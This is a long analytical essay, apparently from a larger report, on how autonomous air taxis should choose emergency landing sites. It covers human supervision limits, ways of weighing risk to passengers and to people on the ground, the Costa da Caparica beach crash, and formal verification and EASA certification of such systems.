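Suppose the air taxi's battery fails while its supervisor is talking to a controller about another aircraft. The taxi has 60 seconds of power left, and its link is working. In the NASA simulation with four air taxis per pilot, radio exchanges averaged 14.6 seconds. The investigators of the Hudson accident allowed a crew 35 seconds to understand the failure and choose a course of action. If the call takes that long to finish and the supervisor then needs 35 seconds to decide, about 10 seconds of power remain, in which the aircraft can cover another 500 metres at 50 metres per second.

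Meanwhile the aircraft has flown up to 2.5 kilometres in whatever direction its software chose. If it headed for the park, the river may be out of reach, and the supervisor can only agree. A supervisor who dropped the call at once would have about 25 seconds, or 1.25 kilometres of flight, left. In both cases the software chooses first, and its choice determines which options remain.

A busy supervisor may take longer to notice. Saephan and Sadler use a simple model in which tasks arrive at random and wait their turn. If the supervisor is busy for a share ρ of the time, a new task waits on average for

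ρ / (1 − ρ) × the average length of a task.

They cite research showing that supervisors do worse when they are busy less than 40% of the time or more than 70%. With tasks of 14.6 seconds, a new task waits an average of about 10 seconds when the supervisor is busy 40% of the time, and 34 seconds at 70%. An alarm would let the supervisor handle an emergency first, so these figures exaggerate the delay for a battery failure that the aircraft reports clearly. They are more realistic for a problem that at first looks like a routine message.

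Better displays could save more time by showing the supervisor the two places within reach, with an estimate of how many people are at each. Many people could choose between them in five seconds. But the designers would have selected the options, and the order in which they appeared would probably influence the choice. The supervisor would add real judgement mainly by noticing something the software had missed, such as an ambulance parked on the grass.

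Other decisions leave much more time. If a passenger has chest pains ten minutes from the destination, a supervisor can speak to the passenger, call a doctor and choose between the nearest pad and one beside a hospital. A thunderstorm ahead may also allow several minutes, although it could affect all three aircraft at once. The case for human authority is strongest when there is time, because a person can then gather information that nobody programmed the aircraft to collect.

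### When the link fails

Even a quick and attentive supervisor cannot intervene without a connection. A building may block the signal, another transmitter may interfere with it, or equipment may break. After a set number of seconds without contact, the aircraft treats the link as lost and follows a stored procedure, such as continuing to its destination, circling, returning to base or landing at a chosen site. Hobbs and Li accept that leaving the human out of the loop may be appropriate where regular communication is impossible.

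Someone has to choose that number of seconds. If it is five, a brief loss of signal could send an air taxi back across the city needlessly. If it is 60 and the battery fails just after the link does, almost all the power will be gone by the time the aircraft stops waiting for instructions. The designer could let a battery failure end the wait immediately, but must then specify what the aircraft should do next.

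A battery failure and a lost link are more likely to happen together if they share a cause. If the link were down for 1% of flying time and its outages had nothing to do with the battery, only one battery failure in a hundred would happen while the supervisor was cut off. But an electrical fault could disable the radio and the motors together, and a fault at the control centre could cut off all three aircraft.

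An operator who wants a person to make every serious decision must still give the aircraft priorities to follow when nobody is able to decide. The only alternative is to ban any flight that could lose its control link, which in practice means nearly all uncrewed flights.

### Confining the machine to approved procedures

Supporters of human authority can reply that, to prepare for a radio failure, an aircraft needs only a few narrow procedures that people have examined and approved, not a general power to choose between victims. Garmin's Autoland, for example, takes over only in defined circumstances and considers only airports as places to land.

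Hobbs and Li describe a system with even less freedom. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, fitted to American F-16 fighters since 2014, takes control when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. It waits until a human pilot would already have acted, then rolls the wings level and pulls up hard. By the time Hobbs and Li wrote, it had been credited with saving 13 pilots. It uses no machine learning, and pilots know exactly what it will do. Its designers put its main task last when they ranked its requirements in advance: "do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions".

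The same approach could work for lost links. If every route stays within reach of a landing pad, a regulator could limit an aircraft that has lost its link to flying to one. The supervisor could also approve the choice of pad in advance and update it while the link works, so the aircraft would always act on a recent human decision.

If three aircraft each needed a fresh approval every minute, and each approval took ten seconds, approvals would take up half the supervisor's time. One radio exchange a minute would bring the total to 74%, above the level at which performance tends to fall. On quiet days, the supervisor would probably start approving pads without looking. Hobbs and Li call this kind of overtrust automation complacency, and note that American investigators found it to be a major factor when a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian. Updating the choice only when conditions change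 would reduce the workload, but software would then have to recognise which changes matter.

Narrow procedures are still the best form of this view. They are predictable, people can review them calmly, and they leave the machine little discretion. But like any plan built around landing pads, they can fail if a fault is worse than expected and puts every pad out of reach. If the designers have approved nothing for that case, the aircraft may keep heading for a pad it cannot reach and land on whatever is underneath when the power runs out.

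## Does a safety standard settle where to make an emergency landing?

An air taxi with four people on board loses power over a city. It can still reach a park, a river or a busy road, and its software estimates how many people would die, on average, at each. The figures below are invented but follow a plausible pattern. The road, for example, is flat and firm, which makes the landing safer for the passengers but doesn't protect the drivers already on it.

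| Landing site | Expected deaths on board | Expected deaths on the ground | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| River | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Road | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

An expected 0.6 deaths means that a hundred such landings would kill about 60 passengers. An operator who wants the fewest deaths overall picks the park. One who gives priority to people on the ground picks the river, and one who gives priority to passengers picks the road.

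A ranked list of principles doesn't help here, because every site endangers someone. A safety target doesn't help either. If this failure happens once every million flight hours, the three choices cause 0.8, 1.0 and 0.9 deaths per million hours, all within a limit of one. If the limit covers only people on the ground, as the JARUS target does, the figures are 0.2, 0 and 0.7, and all three choices still meet it.

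A regulator could tighten the limit on total deaths to 0.85, so that only landing in the park would meet it. But if the manufacturer then fitted better batteries that halved the failure rate, the totals would fall to 0.4, 0.5 and 0.45, and the operator could again choose any of the three. Battery reliability has nothing to do with whether passengers or drivers should bear the danger.

The better batteries would still save more lives than the best choice of site, at least 0.4 per million hours compared with 0.2. But some failures would remain, and the operator has to choose a landing site for those. Choosing a better one may cost nothing.

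### Passengers and people on the ground

The three operators disagree about how much worse a death on the ground is than a death on board. Call that ratio w. Each site then has a score, and the lowest score wins:

- Park: 0.6 + 0.2w
- River: 1.0
- Road: 0.2 + 0.7w

If all deaths count equally, w is 1 and the park ranks first as a landing site. It ranks first for any w between 0.8 and 2. The road ranks first if w is below 0.8, and the river does if w is above 2.

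The main reason to give people on the ground extra weight is that they never agreed to the risk. Unlike someone asleep on the grass, the passengers bought a ticket, benefit from the flight and could have taken a train.

But passengers agree to a small chance of a crash. That doesn't mean they agree to land in the river to protect people in the park, particularly if the operator never told them about the rule. A four-year-old passenger hasn't agreed to either. Some of the people in the park may also use air taxis. An operator could make the consent more real by publishing its rule before people book, but customers could then choose whichever company promised to protect them first, which would give companies a commercial reason to promise it.

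Consent is a decent reason for setting w above 1. It doesn't supply a figure, though, and the river needs one above 2.

There is also an argument for a w below 1. The passengers have entrusted their lives to the operator, so it owes them a care that it doesn't owe everyone else. But most people would think badly of a bus driver who drove onto a crowded pavement to give the passengers a softer stop.

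Comparing each person's risk instead of the total gives a different result, though it doesn't necessarily favour people on the ground. Each passenger has a 15% chance of dying in the park, 25% in the river and 5% on the road. If the danger to people already on the road is spread evenly among 20 of them, each has a 3.5% chance of dying. A designer who wanted to minimise the risk to the worst-placed person would therefore choose the road, even though more people would die there on average than in the park.

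### Steering towards someone

Flight instructors often teach decision-making with the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it on to a track where it will kill one. The problem comes from the philosopher Philippa Foot's *The Problem of the Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967), which first mentions a pilot who is about to crash and must decide whether to steer towards a less inhabited area. Foot then replaced the pilot with a tram driver to make a closer parallel with another case. In her view, the driver will kill someone whatever happens, so the choice is between two duties not to harm, and the driver should do the least injury. Someone who would have to create a new danger to rescue others is in a different position.

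On that reasoning, the air taxi should go to the park. But many people would also care where it was already heading. Suppose it will come down in the river unless it turns. Turning towards the road would improve the passengers' chances by endangering drivers who had been safe. That seems worse than failing to turn away from a road it was already approaching.

The distinction is harder to apply to a designer than to a pilot. A pilot who carries straight on may not have had time to do anything else, but a designer has to write the instruction to carry on as well as the instruction to turn, and can foresee the results of both.

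Software could still give the distinction some weight, for instance by turning the aircraft towards new people only if the turn at least halved the expected deaths. No turn does in this example, so the aircraft would continue to whichever site lay ahead. The direction it happened to be pointing when the battery failed would then determine whether the drivers or the passengers faced most of the danger.

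### Necessity

The law has long dealt with people who harm someone to prevent a worse harm. Its doctrine of necessity sometimes allows a person to break a rule in an emergency. In *Killing by Autonomous Vehicles and the Legal Doctrine of Necessity* (2017), Filippo Santoni de Sio looked to English and American law on necessity for guidance on programming self-driving cars.

He distinguishes between a justification and an excuse. An act is justified if it was the right thing to do in the circumstances, and excused if it was wrong but the person could hardly have been expected to do better. A pilot who swerved on to the road in terror of drowning might have an excuse, but a company that programmed the same swerve would need a justification.

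Landing in the park looks easiest to justify because it causes the least total harm. But courts have been wary of letting people trade lives. In 1884 an English court convicted two shipwrecked sailors, Dudley and Stephens, of murder for killing a cabin boy to stay alive, and rejected their defence of necessity. The air taxi's case is different because the landing doesn't require anyone in the park to die. Deaths there would be an unwanted and fairly unlikely side effect.

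Santoni de Sio also considers how obligations, rights, responsibility and authority limit the use of lethal force. For the air taxi, these considerations conflict. The operator has obligations to its passengers, but it is also responsible for bringing the danger over the park.

Conclusions about cars don't transfer neatly to aircraft. A car can usually brake, which reduces the harm to everyone, and its obvious default is to stay in its lane, but an aircraft without power has to come down somewhere. A strong shell protects a car's occupants, who often face less danger than a pedestrian, while the passengers in an air taxi may well face the most. Drivers, cyclists and pedestrians all take part in road traffic and follow its rules, but someone having a picnic takes no part in aviation. An aircraft may also have a minute before it hits something, compared with a second for a car, which makes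 it harder to call the result an accident that nobody could have thought about. A rule for cars, such as the one in German statute, would therefore need new arguments before anyone applied it to aircraft.

### An aircraft with nobody on board

If the air taxi is flying empty to collect its next customer, landing in the river kills no one, though the company loses an aircraft. With no passengers to protect, the operator who counts all deaths alike and the one who puts people on the ground first would now both choose the river.

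The change is gradual. If each passenger has the same chance of dying as before, the total expected deaths depend on how many seats are occupied:

| People on board | Park | River | Road | Fewest deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.70 | River |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.75 | River |
| 4 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.90 | Park |
| 6 | 1.10 | 1.50 | 1.00 | Road |

A rule that simply minimises deaths would send the same aircraft to three different places depending on how many passengers it was carrying. Some people will accept this because it follows from counting everyone equally. But a driver could fairly object to being in more danger because the air taxi above is full.

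Dubot used the word "sacrificability" for his idea of deliberately crashing an uncrewed aircraft to avert a danger. The idea makes most sense when the aircraft carries no passengers, because a rule requiring it to protect itself then mainly protects the owner's money.

Including the aircraft's value in the same score as human lives can distort the choice. Suppose an operator values a death at £2 million and the empty aircraft at £1 million. Landing in the park saves the aircraft but carries an expected 0.2 deaths, valued at £400,000. Landing in the river destroys the aircraft and harms nobody. The park is £600,000 cheaper on these figures, so the software would endanger people there to save an empty aircraft. Strictly ranking people above property avoids this, but doesn't settle which site to use when there are passengers on board.

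The software's choice also depends on whether anyone is on board, and a seat sensor can be wrong. If it shows an empty cabin when there are four passengers, the aircraft goes to the river instead of the park. If it shows four passengers when there are none, the aircraft goes to the park instead of the river. Either error adds 0.2 expected deaths. With these numbers, a designer who counts all deaths alike should have the software treat the cabin as occupied or empty, whichever is more likely. A designer who thinks a death on the ground is worse should be readier to treat the cabin as empty.

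In practice, an engineer may rule out the river long before any of this. In The Engineer, Ian Foster of the drone maker Animal Dynamics describes landing software that divides a camera image into types of terrain. It keeps runways and low vegetation as possible sites, and rejects "water, urban structures, or major roads". Of the air taxi's three sites, such software would keep only the park. With four people on board, the park also has the fewest expected deaths. But the software would still select the park with nobody on board, which would put people on the ground at risk for no good reason. The engineers who labelled water as unsuitable were probably thinking about whether an aircraft could land there safely, not about who should bear the danger.

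### The landing at Costa da Caparica

On 2 August 2017 a flying instructor and a student took off from Cascais, near Lisbon, in a Cessna 152, a two-seat training aircraft. Their route crossed the mouth of the Tagus towards the beaches of Costa da Caparica. GPIAAF's *Inflight engine shutdown followed by loss of control inflight* (2018), the final report of Portugal's air and rail accident investigators, describes the accident that followed.

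The engine stopped without warning at about 1,250 feet in rough air, probably because a carburettor valve had stuck. The instructor told the student to fly straight ahead while he tried to restart it. He began looking for somewhere to land only at 400 to 500 feet, with roughly 30 seconds left. He chose a stretch of sand that seemed to have fewer people on it, and the student flashed the landing lights to warn them. The aircraft stalled before reaching the chosen spot and hit the sand hard. It took 245 metres to stop, and in that distance it struck and killed a man of 56 and a girl of eight. Two women suffered minor injuries trying to get out of its way. Neither pilot was hurt.

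The investigators later made three test flights from the estimated point of the failure, in a similar aircraft and similar weather. They could not get back to Cascais. They saw a few places near the point of failure where a landing might have been possible, and at least three when they flew straight on across the river, as the instructor had. The flights showed which places a pilot could have reached, but not how crowded each had been that August afternoon.

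The sea was another option. The aircraft carried no life jackets, and the flying school could not show that the instructor had ever trained for a landing on water. GPIAAF thought this might explain why the crew did not consider one. It also warned that a small aircraft may well turn over or sink quickly, even in a calm sea. Equipment can change where it is right to land. If flotation gear in the air taxi cut the expected drownings from 1.0 to 0.7, the river would have the fewest expected deaths of the three sites, and the operator who counts all deaths alike would switch to it.

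Several news outlets claimed that textbooks tell pilots to ditch in the sea when beaches are busy, and that the investigators had said the same. The Portugal News reported that the bureau replied that it gives no opinion on what the people involved should have done outside its published reports. The final report recommends that instructors have the training to choose a landing site, including the water when that poses "a lower risk to the aircraft, its crew or third parties". This wording doesn't settle what to do if ditching is safer for the people on the beach but more dangerous for the crew, as it may well be.

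Prosecutors had accused the instructor, three people from the flying school and three from the aviation regulator, including its president. According to Portugal Resident's *‘Killer pilot’ to face trial for beach deaths*, the court in Almada decided to try only the instructor. The charges were negligent homicide and dangerous operation of an aircraft.

The court acquitted the pilot on 14 May 2024, according to Notícias ao Minuto's *"Justice is done". Plane pilot that crashed in Caparica acquitted* (2024). It accepted that he could not have returned to Cascais or reached a quieter beach nearby, and that landing on the water was not an option. Portugal Resident's *Court acquits pilot who killed two by landing on packed beach* gives the reason that ditching would almost certainly have killed both people on board. The prosecutors had argued that he exchanged the danger to those two for the "certain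 death of others".

Both arguments treated a risk as a certainty. Hundreds of people were on the beach and two died, so a death there was at most likely, not certain. The danger the investigators described in ditching was also well short of near-certain death for the crew. If one option is sure to kill and the other isn't, there is little need to compare the risks. A designer who had to give software a figure for each risk would find that comparison harder to avoid.

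Lisbon's Court of Appeal later overturned the acquittal. Portugal Resident's *Pilot was wrong to land on packed beach in August, killing beachgoers* reports that it convicted the instructor of negligent homicide and gave him a prison sentence, suspended for four years on condition that he take an aviation safety course. The judges found that he was seriously negligent in trying to restart the engine "instead of immediately choosing a safe place to land". The conviction therefore rests on his delay, and leaves open how much danger a pilot must accept to spare strangers and whether the instructor should have chosen the sea once he was down to 400 feet.

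The case supports van Dijk's argument that a machine should have a landing place ready before anything goes wrong. About two minutes passed between the failure and the crash, and a computer could have used that time to look for a site while trying to restart the engine. If it had chosen a site at 1,250 feet, there might have been no dilemma.

A rule can also be wrong outside the conditions it was written for. The instructor said he had flown ahead because the procedure told him to look for a site within 30 degrees of his course. That procedure applies to engine failures just after take-off, and he was already cruising. If an engineer assigned the rule to the wrong phase of flight, software would repeat this mistake whenever an engine failed in that phase. The instructor also tried to avoid people, but the aircraft did not come down where he aimed, so software that scores landing sites would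 have to account for the chance of missing them.

### Are such choices too rare to matter?

Van Dijk told FLYING Magazine that choosing whom to kill "arises more naturally in a driving situation than in the air". He said an aircraft's system can learn to avoid anything it can see unless it is "really sure" that it wants to land on it. This is persuasive for an aircraft with power, which can climb or go round, but an aircraft without power has to land on something.

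The best evidence would be a count of how often emergency landings kill people on the ground and how often the pilot had another site within reach. The figures that GPIAAF, the Portuguese accident investigator, took from American accident data are much more limited. In 2015, engine-related failures on training flights in the United States led to 24 accidents, two of them fatal. These figures cover one year and one kind of flying, and they do not separate deaths on the ground from deaths on board or relate the accidents to hours flown. GPIAAF also notes that an engine failure does not always lead to an accident, so the data may leave out pilots who chose a good site and landed without damage.

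Accident categories also describe what went wrong with the flight and leave out the options the pilot had to choose between. The Caparica crash counts as an engine failure followed by a loss of control. A researcher looking for dilemmas would have to read the reports one by one.

Without good data, a rough calculation at least shows what the claim depends on. If the rate is again one power failure per million flight hours, and one failure in ten leaves no site where everyone would be safe (both figures are guesses), someone who spends 100 hours a year in air taxis would face such a landing once in 100,000 years. A company whose fleet flies two million hours a year would face one every five years, and a country with 20 such companies would see four a year.

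The choice is too rare for a passenger to worry about, but whoever writes the rule can be almost certain that it will be used if the industry grows to that size. Regulators also don't usually leave something unexamined because it is rare. Engineers have to analyse catastrophic system failures in an airliner in detail, and at one in ten million hours, these landings would be a hundred times more frequent than the limit for such failures.

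If better planning meant that only one failure in a thousand left no safe site, the same country would see one such landing every 25 years. It would then be reasonable to spend little time on the ranking and more on parachutes or batteries. The claim that dilemmas are too rare to matter may be true, but companies that make it would need to show how often their aircraft will have an empty place to land within reach. They could work this out from their planned routes before carrying passengers.

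### The route decides first

The choice of route affects who is in danger on every flight, including all those on which nothing fails. Suppose the direct route spends two minutes over the part of the city where the park, the river and the road are the only places to land. A detour follows the river for six minutes, and the river is the only place within reach. Over a hundred million flights, the two compare as follows:

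| Route | Power failures | Deaths on board | Deaths on the ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, landing in the park | 3.3 | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| Along the river | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The detour prevents less than one death on the ground and causes eight more on board, partly because the aircraft spends longer in the air. It might still be the right choice for an aircraft carrying only parcels, since nobody would be on board. When there are passengers, choosing the route requires the same judgement about the value of w as choosing where to make an emergency landing. But a route planner makes that judgement during routine work, and may think of it as a matter of noise or journey time.

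Using a single rule for a whole fleet also concentrates the danger. If a hundred pilots lost power over the same spot, some would try for the park and others for the river or the road, which would spread the danger across all three places. Aircraft following the same rule would all go to the park, so people who use it every day would face more of the risk than people who have their own gardens.

The software could pick one of the three sites at random. This would spread the danger more evenly, but it would raise the average from 0.8 to 0.9 deaths per failure, and controllers and ambulance crews would not know where the aircraft was going. Varying the routes from day to day would share the risk better, because it does so before anything has gone wrong and the aircraft stays predictable in an emergency. Operators could also have a person approve the landing sites along each route before the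 flight, which Foster describes as one of the steps towards full autonomy.

Regulators and air traffic services shape these choices too. At Caparica, the route limited small aircraft to 1,000 feet, and GPIAAF listed this among the factors that contributed to the accident. In still air, an aircraft that loses power at twice the height can glide about twice as far, which gives it roughly four times the area in which to find an empty place to land. The flying school had also not assessed the risks of the route. In December 2017 the investigators recommended that Portugal's air traffic service raise the limit if it could do so safely. The service agreed with the idea but had not made the change when the final report came out a year later.

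## Can ethical safeguards be specified and checked well enough to certify?

An air taxi that makes an emergency landing on a picnic may have failed in any of three ways. Its software may not have followed the operator's policy on emergency landings. The software may have followed the policy exactly, but the policy was bad. Or the policy may have been sound, but the software misidentified the picnic as grass in the camera image.

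Before certifying the aircraft, a regulator would want evidence that its software works correctly, its policies are sound and its information is accurate. Verification means showing that the software does what its specification says, and validation means showing that the specification, including its policies, is the right one. Neither helps much if the aircraft's information is wrong.

### Does the software follow the policy?

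Tests of a landing program cover only some examples, whereas model checking can show that something never happens. The model has to be small enough to search, so it leaves out wind, motors and camera images. Dennis and colleagues built an agent that picks the least serious violation from a ranked list. The model of this agent consists mainly of its beliefs, such as "an empty field is available", and the choices it makes based on them.

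*Verifiable Machine Ethics* (Dennis, 2023) describes three searches of the aircraft's behaviour. In one, the plans had no fixed content, and the checker assigned them every combination of violated principles. The agent always selected the plan with the least serious violations. In another, the plans and their consequences were fixed, but the checker varied which plans were available. Four landing sites, each available or not, gave 16 combinations, and the aircraft landed on the road only when no empty field was available. The third search varied whether each plan worked when the agent tried it.

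Dennis and colleagues give the exact properties for an early prototype, in the test where another aircraft approaches head-on. One of them reads:

□(B concern(φ₄) → B others_violate([φ₄]))

The box means "always", B means "the agent believes", and φ₄ is the principle against colliding with an aircraft. The formula means that whenever the agent's chosen plan risks hitting an aircraft, the agent believes that every plan it has not yet tried violates the same principle. Three similar formulas cover the less serious principles. Each check covered 54 states and took less than half a minute on a desktop computer. Together, the formulas guarantee that the agent accepts a violation only when every remaining plan involves one at least as serious.

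"At least as grave" is a weaker condition than it sounds. Once turning left has failed, the agent rightly chooses to return to base rather than make an emergency landing. But an agent that chose the landing would also satisfy all four formulas, because both plans violate the gravest principle. Dennis and colleagues point out that further properties can establish that the agent always picks the most ethical option, but whoever certifies the aircraft has to notice that the first four are not enough.

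The number of cases to search also grows quickly as principles are added. With four principles, a plan can violate any of 16 combinations of them, so there are 4,096 ways to label three plans. With ten principles, there are more than a billion. Model checkers can skip many cases that make no difference, but Dennis and colleagues did not settle how well their method would scale.

These results all concern what the agent decides given its beliefs. Dennis and colleagues (2016) claim only that the agent picks the most ethical plan "to the best of its beliefs". In workshop slides, Fisher (2015) explains that verifying such an agent establishes "what it tries to do", not what the whole system does.

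*Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes how researchers encoded the UK's rules of the air and verified that an agent always followed them, which is more than anyone can establish about a human pilot.

### What cheaper proofs change

Formal verification used to take experts years, which was a good reason not to prove much about a complete program. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's Claude model proved security properties of the compiled code in 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

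According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 points at which test programs enter the libraries. For inputs under 64 megabytes and a model of one type of processor and operating system, the proofs show that the program exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion.

A similar proof would be useful for an air taxi, because a program that freezes during an emergency cannot choose a landing site. The proof would also cover the instructions that the processor runs, whereas Dennis and colleagues checked an agent written in a research language.

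The same technique might show that the software follows its policy. An assertion is a statement in the code that the program checks as it runs. An engineer could write an assertion that no available site ranks better than the chosen one. Proving that this assertion never fails would prove that the agent follows its ranking.

But proving that an agent obeys a ranking does not show that the ranking is right. An AI system could quickly and correctly prove that an agent obeys the reversed list printed with the brake-failure test, and the agent would still steer into the crewed aircraft.

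*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026), a blog post from the formal verification company Runtime Verification, makes the general point that a checked proof covers only its own model and specification. As proofs become easier to produce, the main difficulty therefore becomes writing the specification and choosing the assumptions. If an AI system also writes the specification by reading the code, it may record a programmer's mistake as the intended behaviour.

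### Is the policy the right one?

An operator could show its policy to passengers, residents and pilots and ask them to approve it. Dennis and Fisher don't think approval is enough, because of their experience with the smart home that refused to evacuate its occupants from a fire after dark. The home's software used the principle of double effect, which comes from Catholic theology. In their version, an action is permissible if it meets five conditions:

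1. The action is not bad in itself.
2. None of its intended consequences is bad.
3. At least one intended consequence is good.
4. No bad consequence is the means to a good one.
5. The good consequences outweigh the bad ones in total.

The −1 for the lights and the +10 for the occupants' safety add up to +9, so the plan to switch on the lights and evacuate meets condition 5 easily.

To decide whether one thing is a means to another, the software removes the first and works out whether the second still happens. At night, nobody gets out without the lights, so the lights count as a means to safety and condition 4 forbids the plan. In daylight, people can see without the lights, so condition 4 does not forbid it. Testing the system only in daylight would not have revealed this fault.

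The simplified model that Dennis and Fisher print has other faults, which they do not discuss. It lists the lights being on as an intended consequence of switching them on, so the −1 breaks condition 2 as well. The only intended consequence it lists for the evacuation is that people leave the house, and it gives that no value, so condition 3 appears to fail too.

Someone approving this model would have read that electricity costs a little, that safety is worth far more, and that people need light to find the door, all of which is true. Dennis and Fisher argue that many people, especially those without training in logic, would have missed the consequence. They did not test this, but the experts who wrote the model missed it themselves, which is fairly good evidence.

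They now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a separate side effect of the lights being on. The −1 then belongs to something that nobody needs in order to see, so it no longer conflicts with conditions 2 and 4. Only the way the engineer drew the chain of causes has changed, not the house or the fire. Because the policy's verdict can depend on such a detail, a signature is not enough of a check.

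### Scenario tests

Dennis and Fisher's remedy is to describe situations in which the right answer is clear and check that the system gives it. Some scenarios can be broad. For example, they tried to verify that the smart home always evacuates in a fire, whatever the other conditions. Others are narrow, such as the requirement that the aircraft land on a public road only if no empty field is available.

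A good broad scenario for the air taxi would be that it never endangers more people merely to avoid damaging itself. The general policy of Dennis and colleagues would fail this test because it would send the aircraft to the crowded park rather than the river to spare the aircraft. That would probably surprise residents who had approved the four principles, which rank people first. Engineers could run the scenario with every number of passengers from zero to six, and with a seat sensor that miscounts them.

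This works only where people agree on the answer. The operators who prefer the park, the river and the road would each write a different test for the same emergency. But they could agree on consistency tests without settling the dilemma. For example, adding twenty people to the park should not make the aircraft more likely to land there, and fitting more reliable batteries should not change the preferred site.

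Dennis and Fisher also suggest that a system that learns its users' values could rerun a set of standard scenarios whenever those values change, and raise an alarm if the results look wrong. An operator could do the same before each update to its landing policy.

### Does the aircraft perceive who is there?

Suppose a failing cargo drone can reach an empty road or a field, and its camera misses a woman walking in the field, so the planner labels the field as empty. Landing on the road might damage property, while landing in the field appears to harm nothing, so the agent picks the field. The software has no bug, and the policy puts people first. The proof still holds, because the agent believed the only alternative was worse. Yet the verified agent would land in the woman's field every time, whereas a coin toss would send the drone there only half the time.

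People are hard to see from the air partly because they are small. From 300 metres up, a camera with a 60-degree field of view covers a strip of ground about 350 metres wide. If the image is 4,000 pixels across, a person's shoulders span about five of them. At 50 metres, they span about 30. The aircraft therefore gets its best view of a site when it has almost arrived, and by then it may not have enough power left to reach another. A narrower lens would show more detail but fewer sites.

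Taking more images helps less when the software misses a person for the same reason each time. Someone lying under a tree, for example, may be hidden in all ten images of a search. If the misses were independent, software that misses a person in 30% of images would miss that person in all ten only about six times in a million. *REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing autonomous systems, gives an example in which software passes if it detects a vehicle in half of the images that should show it, but whether that is good enough depends on which images it misses.

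An operator also can't tell from a detector's error rate alone how often a field reported as empty has someone in it, because that depends on how many fields are occupied. Suppose a detector misses the people in 5% of occupied fields and never reports people who are not there. The figures below are worked examples, not measurements.

| Share of fields with people in them | Chance that an "empty" field is occupied | Miss rate needed to cut that chance to 1% | Occupied fields in a trial with no misses |
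|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2% | 2.4% | 130 |
| 60% | 7% | 0.7% | 450 |
| 90% | 31% | 0.1% | 2,700 |

The last column gives roughly how many occupied fields a trial would have to include, with no misses, to support the required miss rate with 95% confidence. The detector with a 5% miss rate is fairly reliable on a quiet morning, but on a hot Sunday afternoon nearly a third of the fields it reports as empty have people in them. A regulator who asked only for the miss rate would not see this difference.

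The operator could make the detector more sensitive, but it would then report more shadows and folded deckchairs as people. Each false alarm removes a good landing site. If the detector reports people at every site within reach, all the sites tie at the most serious rank, and lesser harms such as damage to the aircraft decide where it lands.

Dennis lists how to get the information needed for ethical reasoning among the field's open questions. One of her earlier projects suggests how to account for this problem in verification. In that project, a robot was meant to stop a person from falling into a hole. She and her colleagues verified that the person would not fall, assuming the robot could always find a safe path whenever it believed the person was in danger. They then used a different kind of model checker to calculate the probability of a fall. An aircraft designer could similarly use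 measured miss rates for detecting people to give the regulator a probability of landing on someone.

### EASA's guidance on AI

A camera system that recognises people will almost certainly use machine learning, which means that engineers train it on examples instead of writing out its rules. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) sorts AI in aviation into four levels:

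- Level 0: the AI gathers and analyses information that has no link to a decision.
- Level 1: it assists a person.
- Level 2: it takes decisions or actions under a person's oversight.
- Level 3: it operates with limited or no human intervention in real time.

In its main guidance, a March 2024 concept paper covering machine learning at Levels 1 and 2, EASA asks for learning assurance, which is evidence that a trained system does its job within stated conditions. The evidence has to cover both the finished software and the training data, including how developers selected and labelled the data and whether it represents the conditions the aircraft will meet. If the air taxi also flies in August, training it on pictures of parks in November would not be enough.

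The guidance also asks for explainability, which means giving users, companies and authorities the information they need to understand the system's purpose, its limits and what its outputs mean. For example, an investigator might need to know that the camera had classed a blanket as grass.

The guidance also includes an ethics-based assessment, which EASA's 2026 summary describes in terms of fairness, non-discrimination and public confidence. A detector that overlooked wheelchair users more often than people on foot would clearly raise a fairness problem. It is less clear that an assessor would ask whether protecting passengers comes before protecting people on the ground, since the summary mentions no ranking of harms.

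On 10 November 2025, EASA responded to the EU's AI Act by proposing detailed specifications on the trustworthiness of AI (NPA 2025-07). *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2026) reports that the proposal prepares for AI-based assistance (Level 1) and teams of people and AI (Level 2). It covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics, and the public had three months to comment. Unmanned Airspace reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 and apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation law.

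In June 2026, EASA published a proposed third issue of its concept paper. Its September summary still calls that issue "proposed" and lists no second rule proposal among its recent work. As of that summary, EASA had no finished guidance of this kind for Level 3 aircraft.

An air taxi with a supervisor on the ground might count as Level 2, but the supervisor can't oversee it when the link fails. EASA suggests that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic "in normal and abnormal operations". If it isn't, it would be sensible to examine the aircraft's behaviour without a link as if it were at Level 3.

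Under EASA's approach, a tool that a company uses may not need its own approval if someone fully and independently verifies its output. An AI system that writes proofs seems to fit this well because a separate program checks each proof, but no such program can check that the specification is the right one.

### Simple monitors

An engineer may be unable to prove much about a complex route planner that uses machine learning, but can add a much simpler monitor that can be verified. The monitor checks each action the planner proposes against a few firm limits and switches to a fallback if the action breaks one. On an air taxi, it could reject any route that goes out of reach of a landing pad. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* includes controlling machine learning and enforcing safety claims among its five "recipes" for verification.

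A monitor is most useful while the aircraft has a better place to land. If every pad is out of reach, the monitor can veto the park and leave the river and the road, but if it vetoes all three, the aircraft has no permitted place to land. The monitor then needs its own ranking of the sites, which makes it more complex. It may also miss the same hazards as the planner. If both rely on the same camera, for example, both can miss a walker in a field. A separate heat-sensing camera would often help, but less so when the ground is about as warm as a person.

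Fisher, Collins and colleagues, in *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems*, propose a broader monitor. The aircraft carries descriptions of how its parts should behave and of the conditions under which the regulator certified it, and keeps checking that both still hold. If a sensor that should report 20 times a second reports only 10 times, the aircraft can treat it as faulty, alert the operator and rely on other sensors. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that it is often harder to catch a sensor that reports on time but gives wrong data. For example, it is easy to notice that a camera has stopped working, but hard to notice that a working camera system cannot recognise a sleeping sunbather.

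### Assurance cases

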